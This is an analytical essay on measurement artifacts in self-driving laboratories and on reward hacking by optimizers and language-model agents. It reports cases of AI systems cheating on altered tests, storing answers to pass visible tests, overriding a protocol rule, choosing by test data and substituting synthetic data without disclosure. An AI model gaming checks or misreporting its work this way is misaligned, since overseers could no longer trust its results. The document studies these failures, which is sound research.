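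Active learning improved the yield of several compounds, including CaFe₂P₂O₉, for which a new route raised it by about 70%. CaFe₂P₂O₉ is also the only one of the critics' 36 compounds for which they marked none of the four problems. This is the opposite of what we would expect if active learning had exploited the measurement, although a single compound proves little.

The poor fits are also evidence against exploitation. The refinement program's objective was a close match between the calculated and measured patterns, so exploiting it would have produced wrong structures with excellent fits. Instead, half of the critics' 36 cases had fits that missed obvious features, which looks more like weak analysis than an over-optimized score.

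A-Lab tried about six recipes per target and needed only one success, so its results were partly selected for luck. If the software wrongly reported the target in 5% of failed attempts, independently each time, six failures would produce at least one false success about a quarter of the time. But repeated attempts cannot explain the disorder problem, because the software would have made that mistake with every recipe for the same target.

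A more important selection took place before the robots started, when the team filtered for predicted compounds that were missing from the ICSD. The Materials Project represents every compound as an ordered structure, so a known disordered material can appear there as an ordered one with no experimental record. The filter tended to collect such cases. This resembles Goodhart's law, because the filter selected for a flaw in the measure of novelty. It isn't measurement exploitation in a closed loop, since no instrument reading guided the choice.

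The same mistake has occurred without a self-driving laboratory. MatterGen, a Microsoft model that proposes new materials, predicted the compound TaCr₂O₆, and chemists made a disordered version of it. Juelsholt found in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was not new and had been in the model's training data. The mistake therefore seems to come from how databases represent disorder.

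### GPT-5 and the cost of a protein

The second project has a much tighter link between readings and choices. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a liquid mixture instead of in living cells. The mixture contains DNA that encodes the protein, lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria), and many salts, buffers and energy sources. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, gave GPT-5 the task of minimizing this quantity for a green fluorescent protein called sfGFP:

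cost per gram = cost of the mixture per liter / grams of protein per liter

The second quantity on the right is the titer. GPT-5 designed 384-well plates, each holding 78 mixtures in four replicates. After the robots incubated a plate, an instrument measured how brightly each well glowed. Every plate also held purified sfGFP at 15 known concentrations, with three wells per concentration, and software used these standards to convert brightness into titer.

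The project ran in six rounds over six months, and people changed a good deal between them:

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | How the team selected designs | Main changes by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Score from an AI reviewer | Adjusted stock solutions to reduce scatter between replicates |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Score from an AI reviewer | Asked GPT-5 to rank its ideas for new ingredients |
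| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Score from an AI reviewer | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | At random | Improved the DNA and lysate; gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, raw data and the best earlier paper |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | At random | Kept a similar approach |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Score against a rubric written by experts | Changed the selection method |

Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures in total, but their counts for the separate rounds add up to 28,008 mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives totals of 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures.

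The cheapest mixture made sfGFP for $422 per gram, 40% below the $698 of the best earlier recipe, which Olsen and colleagues published in 2025. Its titer was 3.04 grams per liter, compared with 2.39 for the earlier recipe. The earlier figures come from Olsen's paper, so the comparison spans two laboratories, each with its own lysate.

It is unclear how much of the saving is due to GPT-5. The largest jump came in round 3, when the tools, data, DNA and lysate all changed at once. The cost of the mixture fell from $1,676 per liter to about $1,283 (422 × 3.04), a saving of $393. All the old ingredients apart from lysate and DNA cost only about $144 per liter, so at least $249 of the saving must have come from using less lysate and DNA. The methods section lists the lower amounts as the standard setting for all reactions, so people may have chosen them, though GPT-5 still had to find mixtures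 that worked well with less of both.

### Safeguards and what they could catch

The project had better controls than most of the circuit and laser experiments. A validation program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out, and from round 3 GPT-5 also received records of liquid-handling errors, reagent lot numbers and actual incubation times. The incubation times mattered because they varied. Some plates stood for 20 hours, others for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, and some spent only 6 hours in a shaking incubator.

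The replicates were useful early on. In its round 0 notebook entries, GPT-5 criticized plates on which the standard deviation among replicates exceeded 40% of the mean. The staff then diluted some stock solutions and changed others that were forming precipitates, and the typical standard deviation fell to 17% of the mean.

Replicates and standards protect less well against an artifact that depends on the mixture. The wells with standards contained lysate and the basic buffer, but saline replaced the ingredients that GPT-5 varied. If one of those ingredients made sfGFP glow more brightly, all four replicates would overstate the titer. The robots diluted each well fourfold with saline before the final reading, which should reduce such an effect. The team also retested the best mixtures in larger plates and in tubes, but again measured them by fluorescence.

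There is no sign that this artifact occurred. The team also ran one of the six best mixtures on a gel, which separates proteins by size and doesn't depend on their glow. The gel showed that sfGFP was present but didn't confirm the exact titer.

The same experiment tested the mixture on twelve other proteins. Six were visible on the gel, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI lists the reliance on one protein as a limitation. GPT-5's task was to make sfGFP cheaply, so a mixture that works for sfGFP but not for some other protein is not an example of measurement exploitation. To find out whether the optimization had made the mixture less versatile, the team would have to test the same twelve proteins with the earlier recipe.

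### When the plate and the tube disagree

Smith and colleagues report six top mixtures, shown here in order of the number of tubes each required. The titers are in grams per liter, with standard deviations.

| Mixture | Cost per gram in tubes | Titer in tubes | Titer in 96-well plates | Titer in 384-well plates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $422 | 3.04 ± 0.30 | 0.66 ± 0.12 | 0.29 ± 0.01 |
| B | $425 | 3.01 ± 0.27 | 0.86 ± 0.24 | 0.33 ± 0.05 |
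| C | $430 | 3.04 ± 0.18 | 1.52 ± 0.32 | 0.72 ± 0.38 |
| D | $446 | 2.92 ± 0.19 | 1.31 ± 0.33 | 0.49 ± 0.05 |
| E | $466 | 2.77 ± 0.19 | 1.28 ± 0.13 | 0.78 ± 0.58 |
| F | $470 | 2.75 ± 0.27 | 2.00 ± 0.49 | 0.53 ± 0.07 |

The loop ran almost entirely on 384-well plates, but the headline cost comes from tubes. The cheapest mixture in tubes, A, has the lowest titer in the small plates. A rank correlation summarizes how far two rankings agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse:

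ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of mixtures and d is the difference between a mixture's two ranks. Ranking the six mixtures by cheapness in tubes and by titer in the 384-well plates gives differences of 5, 3, 1, 0, 4 and 3. The squares of these differences add up to 60, so ρ = 1 − 360/210 = −0.71. With the 96-well plates, the correlation is −0.77.

Oxygen probably explains much of the gap between plates and tubes. The liquid in a tube has five times as much surface per unit of volume as the liquid in a small well, and the team shook the tubes but left most of the small plates still under foil seals. A mixture that works well with little oxygen would do well in the plates but might have no advantage in a tube. The plate titer would still be accurate for the plate, and would be a poor guide to T only if T is the cost in tubes. OpenAI counts good performance in low-oxygen plates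 as an advantage for automated laboratories.

The table illustrates such a gap but does not prove it. With only six mixtures, two unrelated rankings would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 14% of the time. The measurements also have large errors. The two highest titers in the small plates, for C and E, have standard deviations of 53% and 74% of their means. In tubes, the titers of A and F differ by 0.29, only about 1.5 standard errors.

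The team also picked these six from thousands of mixtures because they performed well. Selecting top performers removes most of the original variation, so the correlation among them is weak evidence of the correlation across all mixtures. If doing well in either format helped a mixture get into the table, the selection alone could produce a negative correlation. A fair test would be to run a few dozen randomly chosen mixtures in both plates and tubes.

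Trusting the small plates would have raised the cost only modestly. E is the cheapest of the six per gram in the plates, and in tubes it costs $466, 10% more than A but 33% less than the earlier recipe.

### A broken rule and an unhelpful reviewer

In one design, GPT-5 tried to override the required 2 microliters of basic buffer to add more of other ingredients. The wells held more than the intended 20 microliters of liquid, and the team changed the validation program to block such designs. Smith and colleagues class the override as a hallucination. It looks a little like reward hacking because the design broke a rule in pursuit of the goal, but nothing suggests that the extra volume made the instrument overstate the titer, so it was not measurement exploitation.

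A unit-conversion error caused the only other flawed plate they found. The error left only glucose and ribose in each well, so the wells made no protein. Two bad plates in 480 is a low rate, but it covers only designs that had already passed validation. A plate that makes no protein is also easier to notice than one whose titers are somewhat too high.

In rounds 0 to 2, another language model, in the role of a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs and their justifications. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in rounds 3 and 4, when the team selected valid designs at random. Smith and colleagues could not establish whether the scores helped. The comparison is weak because other things changed between rounds and the laboratory ran only the selected designs. Still, the result gives no reason to trust an AI reviewer's score as a substitute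 for an experiment. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, mention a similar problem with ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish the agent's correct results from flawed ones.

### A thin public record

Neither project provides a clear case in which a closed loop settled on a recipe and an independent measurement then showed that the gain was an artifact. The SPINBOT solar-cell campaign doesn't either, because its best films made good cells. The evolved radio and the noise-like laser pulses are clearer examples than anything from these newer laboratories. Specialist papers may contain other cases.

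Good controls could be part of the explanation. The GPT-5 project calibrated every plate and retested its best results. Some laboratories also measure something close to the target property, which makes artifacts less likely.

Standard advice on running these laboratories is not designed to find artifacts. *Driving school for self-driving labs* (Snapp and Brown, 2023) draws on a campaign of more than 25,000 experiments over two years and recommends several plots for operators to watch. One compares the surrogate model's predictions with the readings. A constant artifact would not stand out in this plot because both the predictions and the readings would include it. Another shows whether the best results lie at the edge of the search range, in which case Snapp and Brown suggest widening the range. This is a sensible way to find better materials, but it can also take the search into conditions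 where nobody has checked the instrument. A third plots the score against a second property, such as toughness against stiffness. Snapp and Brown recommend it mainly for picturing the results, but it might reveal an artifact as an odd combination of the two values.

Many campaigns may also have been too small to encounter a large measurement artifact. SPINBOT tried at most 24 recipes. If one recipe in 1,000 had a large artifact, a random sample of 24 would include one about 2% of the time. At the same rate, a random sample of 29,527 mixtures, the number in the GPT-5 project, would include about 30. Small size therefore can't explain the lack of a clear case in that project, and it will explain less as laboratories run more experiments. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week.

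Finally, failures may go unpublished or unnoticed, as with the circuits and lasers. Leeman and colleagues could challenge A-Lab only because its team had published the diffraction patterns along with the success count. The correction still took almost 26 months to appear.

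## Do stronger optimizers find artifacts sooner?

Simple genetic algorithms were enough to produce the evolved radio and the noise-like laser pulses. Laboratories now give optimization tasks to language-model agents that write code, fit their own models and draw on a good deal of chemical knowledge. A stronger optimizer often reaches a flaw in the instrument sooner because it is better at finding high readings, whatever their cause. But "stronger" covers at least four different abilities, and some of them can delay or prevent exploitation.

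### Four kinds of strength

A stronger optimizer may simply run more trials. In the film example where the true value rose and then fell, each trial had a 0.1% chance of landing on an artifact, so the chance of landing on one at least once grew from 9.5% in 100 trials to 63% in 1,000. A faster robot finds the artifact at an earlier date, but not in fewer experiments.

An optimizer may also make better use of each trial. If a surrogate model steers the search toward high readings and so raises p, the chance of finding an artifact in a single trial, from 0.1% to 2%, the chance of finding one within 100 trials rises from about 9.5% to 87%. The laboratory then has even odds of having found an artifact by the 35th trial instead of the 693rd.

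Whether a surrogate raises p depends on what surrounds the artifact. If more light escapes as a film gets rougher, the gradual rise in brightness leads the model toward rougher films. An isolated artifact, such as a narrow band of recipes that makes a strongly absorbing by-product, has no such trend leading to it. A model that settles early on a good ordinary region may sample the rest of the space less than random trials would. If p falls to 0.01%, the chance of finding the artifact within 100 trials is 1%.

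Giving an optimizer control of more settings can let it find an artifact it otherwise couldn't. Suppose the artifact appears only when the antisolvent volume is in the top 5% of its range and the hotplate temperature is in the top 2%. An optimizer that controls both can find the artifact in 0.1% of the search space, but it can't find it if the laboratory fixes the temperature at an ordinary value. Extra control can also make an artifact harder to find. If the artifact also needs a third setting in the top tenth of its range, and the laboratory had been holding it there, letting the optimizer vary that setting shrinks the region to 0.01% of the space. Control over the measurement itself is more worrying, because a longer exposure time or a looser threshold for a good fit can raise the reading without changing the film.

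Finally, an optimizer may know how the instrument or the grader works. An agent that knows rough films let out more light could make a rough film on its first trial or avoid roughness altogether. This knowledge can therefore push p close to 100% or close to zero. A new model usually brings several of these abilities at once, so comparisons between "more capable" and "less capable" systems are hard to interpret.

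### The argument, premise by premise

The case for faster exploitation needs four premises:

1. The search space contains artifacts.
2. Some artifacts give higher readings than the best honest candidate.
3. The optimizer chooses by the readings alone.
4. A stronger optimizer finds high readings at a faster rate.

If the first two hold, the highest reading in the space is an artifact. An optimizer that relies only on readings and keeps getting better at finding the highest one must eventually reach it.

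A proxy like photoluminescence almost certainly has artifacts, but a campaign may stay within a range where they are small, as SPINBOT's apparently did.

The premise that artifacts outscore the best honest candidate is less secure. It seems to have been false for the evolved radio. If Layzell's score counted both of its terms in volts, a radio scored at most about 3.05, while a steady oscillator that met his standard scored at least 3.07. The searches that ended in radios had stopped at an easier but lower-scoring solution, and a stronger search might have replaced the radios with oscillators. A ceiling on the score also limits how far an artifact can outscore an honest candidate. Chemical yield cannot exceed 100%, so once an honest recipe measures 99%, an artifact can score only slightly higher. The premise is most likely to hold when the reading has no ceiling and honest candidates have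 stopped improving.

Ordinary Bayesian optimization and genetic algorithms choose what to try next from the readings alone, unless someone builds in other checks. In *OPERA*, agents that received checks on physical conditions as well as the score made far fewer false improvements, which suggests that the argument depends heavily on the optimizer using only the readings. A language-model agent can also look at raw spectra or stop to question a result, and the main objection to the argument is based on that ability.

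The fourth premise is true by definition if "strength" means skill at raising the measured value. Most experiments instead vary model size or the score on some general test, and whether the premise holds for strength in those senses is an open question.

### The experiments of 2022

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was among the first studies to systematically vary an agent's strength while keeping a flawed reward fixed. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat whatever earned it reward. The agents acted in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and blood-glucose control, and in an Atari game, under nine proxy rewards that differed from the true reward in known ways. The team mainly varied the size of the neural network, but also tested the effects of training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality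 of its observations.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car merging onto a highway. The true reward favors short commutes, but the proxy measures average speed. Smaller networks merged and slowed the other cars a little. Beyond a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the ramp. The more numerous cars already on the highway then kept their speed, so the proxy rose while the people on the ramp were stuck. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition, and they warn that the trend in smaller networks would not have predicted it. The true reward dropped under five of the nine proxies, abruptly in four.

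Making the optimizer stronger was sometimes harmless. One Atari proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned a higher game score. The effect also depended on how the optimizer was made stronger. Pan and colleagues list no misalignment for another Atari proxy, which gives too little weight to smooth movement, but when they trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell.

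Finer control in the traffic simulation lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. The four-premise argument does not predict this, because the agent did worse without finding a higher proxy reward.

Two of the five failures look more like badly chosen goals than faulty readings. The glucose agent reduced patients' medical risk, which its proxy rewarded, and failed only because the true reward counted the cost of treatment. The epidemic agent imposed restrictions early, and the true reward included the political damage from doing so. The traffic cases are closer to a laboratory in which a film gets brighter without improving the cell.

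In the same year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true score changes as optimization increases, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments of a language model's answers are expensive, so a large reward model, a network that scores answers, played the part of the humans and supplied the true or "gold" score. Smaller reward models, trained on its preferences, served as the flawed instrument. The team optimized a language model against a small reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest score wins. The alternative was reinforcement learning. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

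R_bon(d) = d · (α_bon − β_bon · d)

R_RL(d) = d · (α_RL − β_RL · log d)

R is the gold score, measured relative to its value before optimization. The distance d measures how far optimization has moved the language model's answers from their original distribution. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization lowers it. Both can depend on the size and training data of the small reward model.

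Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each d corresponds to a number of answers. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, the best of about 147 answers, and returns to its starting level only at d = 4, the best of about 24 million. This decline is much gentler than in the film example, where 10,000 trials were enough to guarantee a bad film. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

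Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. The decline weakened as they increased the size of the small reward models, so a better instrument allowed more search.

Using a larger optimizer made little difference. Gao and colleagues trained language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger one started with a better gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was nearly identical. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result, which Gao and colleagues found counterintuitive, counts against the idea that a bigger model automatically exploits a flawed score faster.

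The distance from the starting model, d, also doesn't show which optimizer is stronger. Reinforcement learning had to move much further than best-of-n for a similar effect, so values of d aren't comparable between the two methods. Gao and colleagues assumed that their models were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately. They warned that their formulas might fail once models could do so, and models now can.

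### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 language models multi-step computing tasks in which shortcuts were available, such as reading a file of precomputed answers. The best-known result compares two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and the same initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which was then trained mostly on worked examples, used an exploit in 0.6% of evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was instead trained directly with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The intervals do not overlap, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models' entire later training differed, rather than a single component of it.

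V3 and R1-Zero differ much less in task success (77.8% and 81.2%) than in exploit rate. At the top of the range, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5% of tasks with no exploits, and OpenAI's o3 succeeded at 87.9% with an exploit rate of 11.8%. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploitation is only about 0.26, which could easily be chance with so few models. What a model was rewarded for in training seems to affect its exploit rate more than its ability does.

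Results from other benchmarks conflict on the effect of capability. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. The models were told to follow the instructions, so any model that passed must have cheated. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer, cheated on 76% of one set of realistic software tasks and 54% of another, but on only 2.9% of a set of simpler problems. However, newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

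*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. Its agents wrote large programs against a visible set of tests, and a hidden set then checked whether the features worked together. Every model came close to full marks on the visible tests, but models with higher general ability lost fewer points on the hidden ones. The paper calls the whole difference between the two scores a reward hacking gap. That label seems too broad, because most of the gap came from programs whose parts did not fit together, and deliberate exploits were rare. The trend therefore partly reflects programming skill. It still matters for laboratories, because overstated results would harm them whether or not the overstatement was deliberate.

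*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted detectable shortcuts in text-based games and tested 12 models. The correlation between a model's hack rate and how often it won without hacking is about 0.33 and drops to 0.08 when the weakest model is excluded.

| Benchmark | Could honest work earn full marks? | More capable models |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | No | Usually cheated more, with Claude as an exception |
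| SpecBench | Yes | Had smaller gaps |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Yes | Showed no clear trend; models built around reinforcement learning exploited more |
| Hack-Verifiable Environments | Yes, though some games were hard | Showed little or no trend |

Part of the disagreement may come from the second premise. In ImpossibleBench, even a more capable model can earn the top score only through an exploit, whereas in SpecBench a correct program passes every test, and a better agent is more likely to write one. Thaman's results fit this explanation. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models when harder tasks offered the same shortcuts but roughly doubled the steps an honest solution needed. Even Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from zero to 1.2%, although that change is too small to be significant by itself. Roth and colleagues also found that most models hacked more as games got harder. A laboratory is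 in the same position when a campaign continues after finding the best honest recipe, because only luck or an artifact can then set a new record.

Rogero's review likewise concludes that the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more often, but finds that their hacks have become more sophisticated. An audit in Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful fixes on one coding benchmark came from looking up a known answer. When the testers sealed the project's history and restricted internet access, the model's score dropped sharply. These restrictions were the software version of fixing the hotplate temperature, because the model was as capable as before but could no longer reach the exploit.

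Most of these figures describe how often models exploit a measure rather than how soon, and the results on timing mostly concern the number of attempts. In runs of ten consecutive word games, Roth and colleagues found that models often needed several games to discover the shortcut, then used it almost every time. Zhong and colleagues found that letting a model resubmit after failed tests raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% and honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

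SpecBench has the clearest example of more search producing a worse result. One agent had written a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it produced a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search program selected it. Across the benchmark, better models reduced the average gap between visible and hidden scores, but longer searches often widened the largest gaps.

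### An agent that understands the instrument

An experienced spectroscopist is better than a novice at getting high readings, but less likely to be misled by a cloudy sample. A capable agent could check every sample for cloudiness without tiring. It could also estimate the artifact b(x) from physics and subtract it, which would turn a misleading reading into a good estimate of the true property. On this view, the premise that the optimizer follows readings alone becomes less accurate as models improve, and the strongest optimizers would be the safest.

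Some evidence from real laboratories supports this. In a campaign to adjust a droplet's contact angle on a surface, the agent in *La Agente Óptima* detected partway through that the measurement had failed, and corrected it. The angle then improved from 71.4° to 67.8°, just above the target range of 64° to 66°. The agent that Wakabayashi and Ogawa tested on failed spectral fits left four films without a value instead of adjusting the analysis until it produced a number. A standard optimizer would have done neither. But a measurement that breaks during a campaign stands out against the earlier readings, and a failed fit is obvious. An artifact that comes from the recipe itself and has been there from the start is harder to notice.

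Understanding the evaluator can also make exploitation easier. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) scored how well language models learned to predict a flawed evaluator during training. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.10 and hacked the evaluator 8% of the time. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 0.60 to 0.65 and hacked it 45% to 50% of the time. This looks like a threshold, but the evidence comes from one environment. An instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 predicted the evaluator best, scoring 0.82, but hacked it 48% of the time, less than the other instruction-tuned models. So a model can learn what the evaluator will accept without exploiting it to the same degree, perhaps because its other training discourages that.

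An agent can also recognize an artifact and still exploit it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and most of the agents that exploited one showed in their own records that they knew something was wrong. In a self-driving laboratory, an agent whose score depends on a reading has a reason to ignore signs that the reading is wrong.

### Finding high readings or checking them

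Whether a stronger optimizer exploits an artifact sooner depends on whether its added ability goes into finding high readings or into checking them. Let q be the share of artifacts that the agent recognizes and rejects. The chance per trial of accepting an artifact is then

p · (1 − q)

A simple optimizer with p at 0.1% and no checks accepts at least one artifact in 9.5% of 100-trial campaigns. An agent that finds artifacts 20 times as fast, with p at 2%, must recognize 95% of them to match that rate, assuming each recognition is independent. If the agent instead recognizes the artifact either every time in a campaign or not at all, recognizing it in 89% of campaigns is enough. In both cases, an agent that improves at searching and checking may still do worse than the simple optimizer if its searching improves faster.

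Current models don't divide their measurements especially well between testing new candidates and repeating old ones. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a simulated protein assay with noisy readings and a budget of 60 measurements. On a computer-generated set of candidates, three models spent between 75% and 94% of their measurements on repeats, while Gemini 3.1 Pro spent 14% and often picked its winner from a single reading. All five ended with a worse candidate than a simple script that varied its current best and spent about 24% on repeats. The models that repeated too much apparently ran short of ideas, since giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats. Gemini's problem was harder to fix, as replacing its final round with repeats of its top candidates recovered only about a quarter of what it lost by picking the wrong one.

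Repeating a measurement guards against random errors in this simulation, but it would not count toward q because it cannot expose an artifact. An agent that spent 90% of its budget on repeats would be slow to reach an artifact, but would then measure the false reading very precisely.

An agent also needs something useful to do when a check fails. Zhong and colleagues gave models the option to flag a faulty task for a human and stop. On one set of impossible tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. A laboratory could similarly allow its agent to return no value for a film, or to end a campaign without a new record.

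*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* compares two kinds of optimizer on the same dye-mixing equipment. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 matched the three target spectra after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimization needed 21 and 34 for the first two and did not match the third within 48. Each method had only one campaign per target. The Bayesian optimizer had to begin with 12 random mixtures, while the agent chose to begin with five carefully spaced ones. Those seven extra starting mixtures account for most of the agent's lead of 11 on each of the first two targets. The agent still looks like the stronger optimizer, mainly because of the third target.

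The agent checked its measurements in ways the Bayesian program did not, testing for drift and looking for errors shared between wavelengths. But it also worked out when the remaining error was mostly noise, then repeated nearly identical mixtures to get a better score from a lucky reading. In the third campaign it ran simulations to find the best way to get lucky readings, though this failed to reduce the error. The Bayesian optimizer also stayed close to its best mixtures late in its campaigns, but it had no way to plan for lucky readings.

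Neither optimizer could detect a weakness in the measurement. The plate reader measured only three wavelengths, and different mixtures can match at all three but differ at others. For the second target, the two methods produced mixtures with similar readings but visibly different colors, so at least one did not reproduce the target's full spectrum. This is more a false match than exploitation, because nothing in the search favored the wrong color. The agent could not use its knowledge here because its instructions called the quantities x and y and never mentioned dyes. An agent that knew it was mixing dyes could have warned that three wavelengths do not determine a color.

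The problem of repeated mixtures has a simpler remedy. The laboratory judged each campaign by its best single reading, so a repeated mixture that got a higher reading by chance counted as progress. Judging each campaign by fresh readings of its final mixture would have removed that advantage.

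## AI agents that choose and judge their own experiments

Some newer systems can change how their experiments are scored, unlike the agent that repeated its dye mixtures to collect lucky readings. An AI scientist agent is a language-model system that plans and runs experiments, analyzes the data and reports the conclusion, so it can improve its reported result without improving the material.

### More ways to raise the number

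A conventional optimizer controls only the conditions x, such as the spin speed of a solar-cell film. Even GPT-5, in the Ginkgo project, designed mixtures while people set up the fluorescence assay and its standards. If an agent also makes the choices about measurement and analysis, written a, the reading becomes

M(x, a) = T(x) + b(x, a) + e(x, a)

The true property T depends only on x, because the analysis a does not change the film. But a can change both the artifact and the random error.

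An agent in charge of the solar-cell films could choose which optical test to use as a proxy for efficiency, refit the calibration that converts light into a score, end the campaign after a good result, or drop outliers. If the robot makes four films with one recipe and the agent discards the dimmest, the average of the other three is too high by about a third of the films' standard deviation. Chemists have good reasons to discard a scratched film, and an agent may too, but discarding becomes a problem when the choice depends on whether it improves the result.

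Suppose a new antisolvent makes no difference at all, and the agent compares it with the old one in 20 ways, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. If the analyses are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Analyses of the same films overlap, which lowers this figure. If they were perfectly correlated, all 20 would succeed or fail together, and the chance of a false success would stay at 5%. If each analysis tests for an improvement with a normally distributed statistic, the chance is about 34% when every pair of statistics has a correlation of 0.5, and about 14% when the correlation is 0.9. Correlated tests also commonly arise when an agent tests repeatedly during a campaign, because each test reuses the earlier batches. An agent that runs an ordinary two-sided test after each of 20 equal batches, and stops at the first success, has about a 25% chance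 of a false success.

Correlation helps only against luck, because all 20 analyses would share any artifact, such as extra brightness from a rougher film.

### Controlled tests of two AI scientists

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. The systems' experiments run on computers, so the closest equivalent to a measuring instrument is a test set, the data held back to measure how well a trained model works. The team invented a task the systems could not have seen before, classifying strings of colored shapes by a hidden rule, and designed a separate test for each of four pitfalls.

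| Pitfall | Test | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Pick four of 20 data sets without knowing their difficulty | Took the first four on the list in 82% of its selections | Drew 47% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers when it saw earlier results, 18% when it did not |
| Training on test data | Corrupt 20% or 30% of the labels, which caps honest accuracy at about 80% or 70% | No leakage in 20 runs | No leakage in 20 runs |
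| Reporting the flattering metric | Offer two equally valid metrics and add errors that lower one of them | Mostly followed the order of the instructions | Reported both in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16 |
| Selecting by test results | Reverse the test scores of five finished experiments | Chose the top candidate in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5% | Chose the top candidate in 31.5% of trials, down from 82.0% |

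The last test matters most for self-driving laboratories. Each system scores its experiments internally to decide which to develop or report. Researchers may use validation data to choose between candidates, but they should use test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five candidates that ranked the same on the training, validation and test data, then reversed only the test scores. The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results in 49% of trials, up from zero before the reversal. A selector that ignored the test data would have chosen as before.

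Selecting the highest test score inflates it, just as selecting the brightest film inflates its measured brightness. The flaw arises because the developers built the systems so that the scoring step can read the test results, and it requires no intent from the language model. Hiding those results until the selection is over should be a fairly easy fix.

Luo and colleagues also tested how well a language model could audit projects for the four pitfalls. For each pitfall, it judged 200 projects, half of them flawed. The team planted some of the flaws by hand because the systems rarely committed them. Given only the finished paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time but still flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten were flawed, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct, so it is better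 suited to choosing which papers a person should read than to rejecting them.

### Invented data and misplaced numbers

The test for leakage unexpectedly showed that both agents sometimes substituted smaller or synthetic data sets. Agent Laboratory evaluated its method on part of the data in one run and on a synthetic data set it had made in another. In its logs, it gave faster training or prototyping as the reason, but it disclosed neither substitution in its papers. The AI Scientist v2 used smaller or synthetic data sets in five of 20 runs. It reported an accuracy above the honest ceiling in all five, though only barely in one, and 100% in three.

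Shah presented the work at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in May 2026, and Library Learning Space (2026) summarized the talk as showing that both systems made up data. The experiments support a slightly narrower claim, that the systems replaced the assigned data with data that were easier to handle and did not always disclose the change. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, replied in NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* that such systems come with disclaimers about human oversight at every stage. His point is fair, but that oversight is much of the work people use these systems to avoid.

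*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer agents on 15 open research problems, most of them from scientists at US national laboratories, with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

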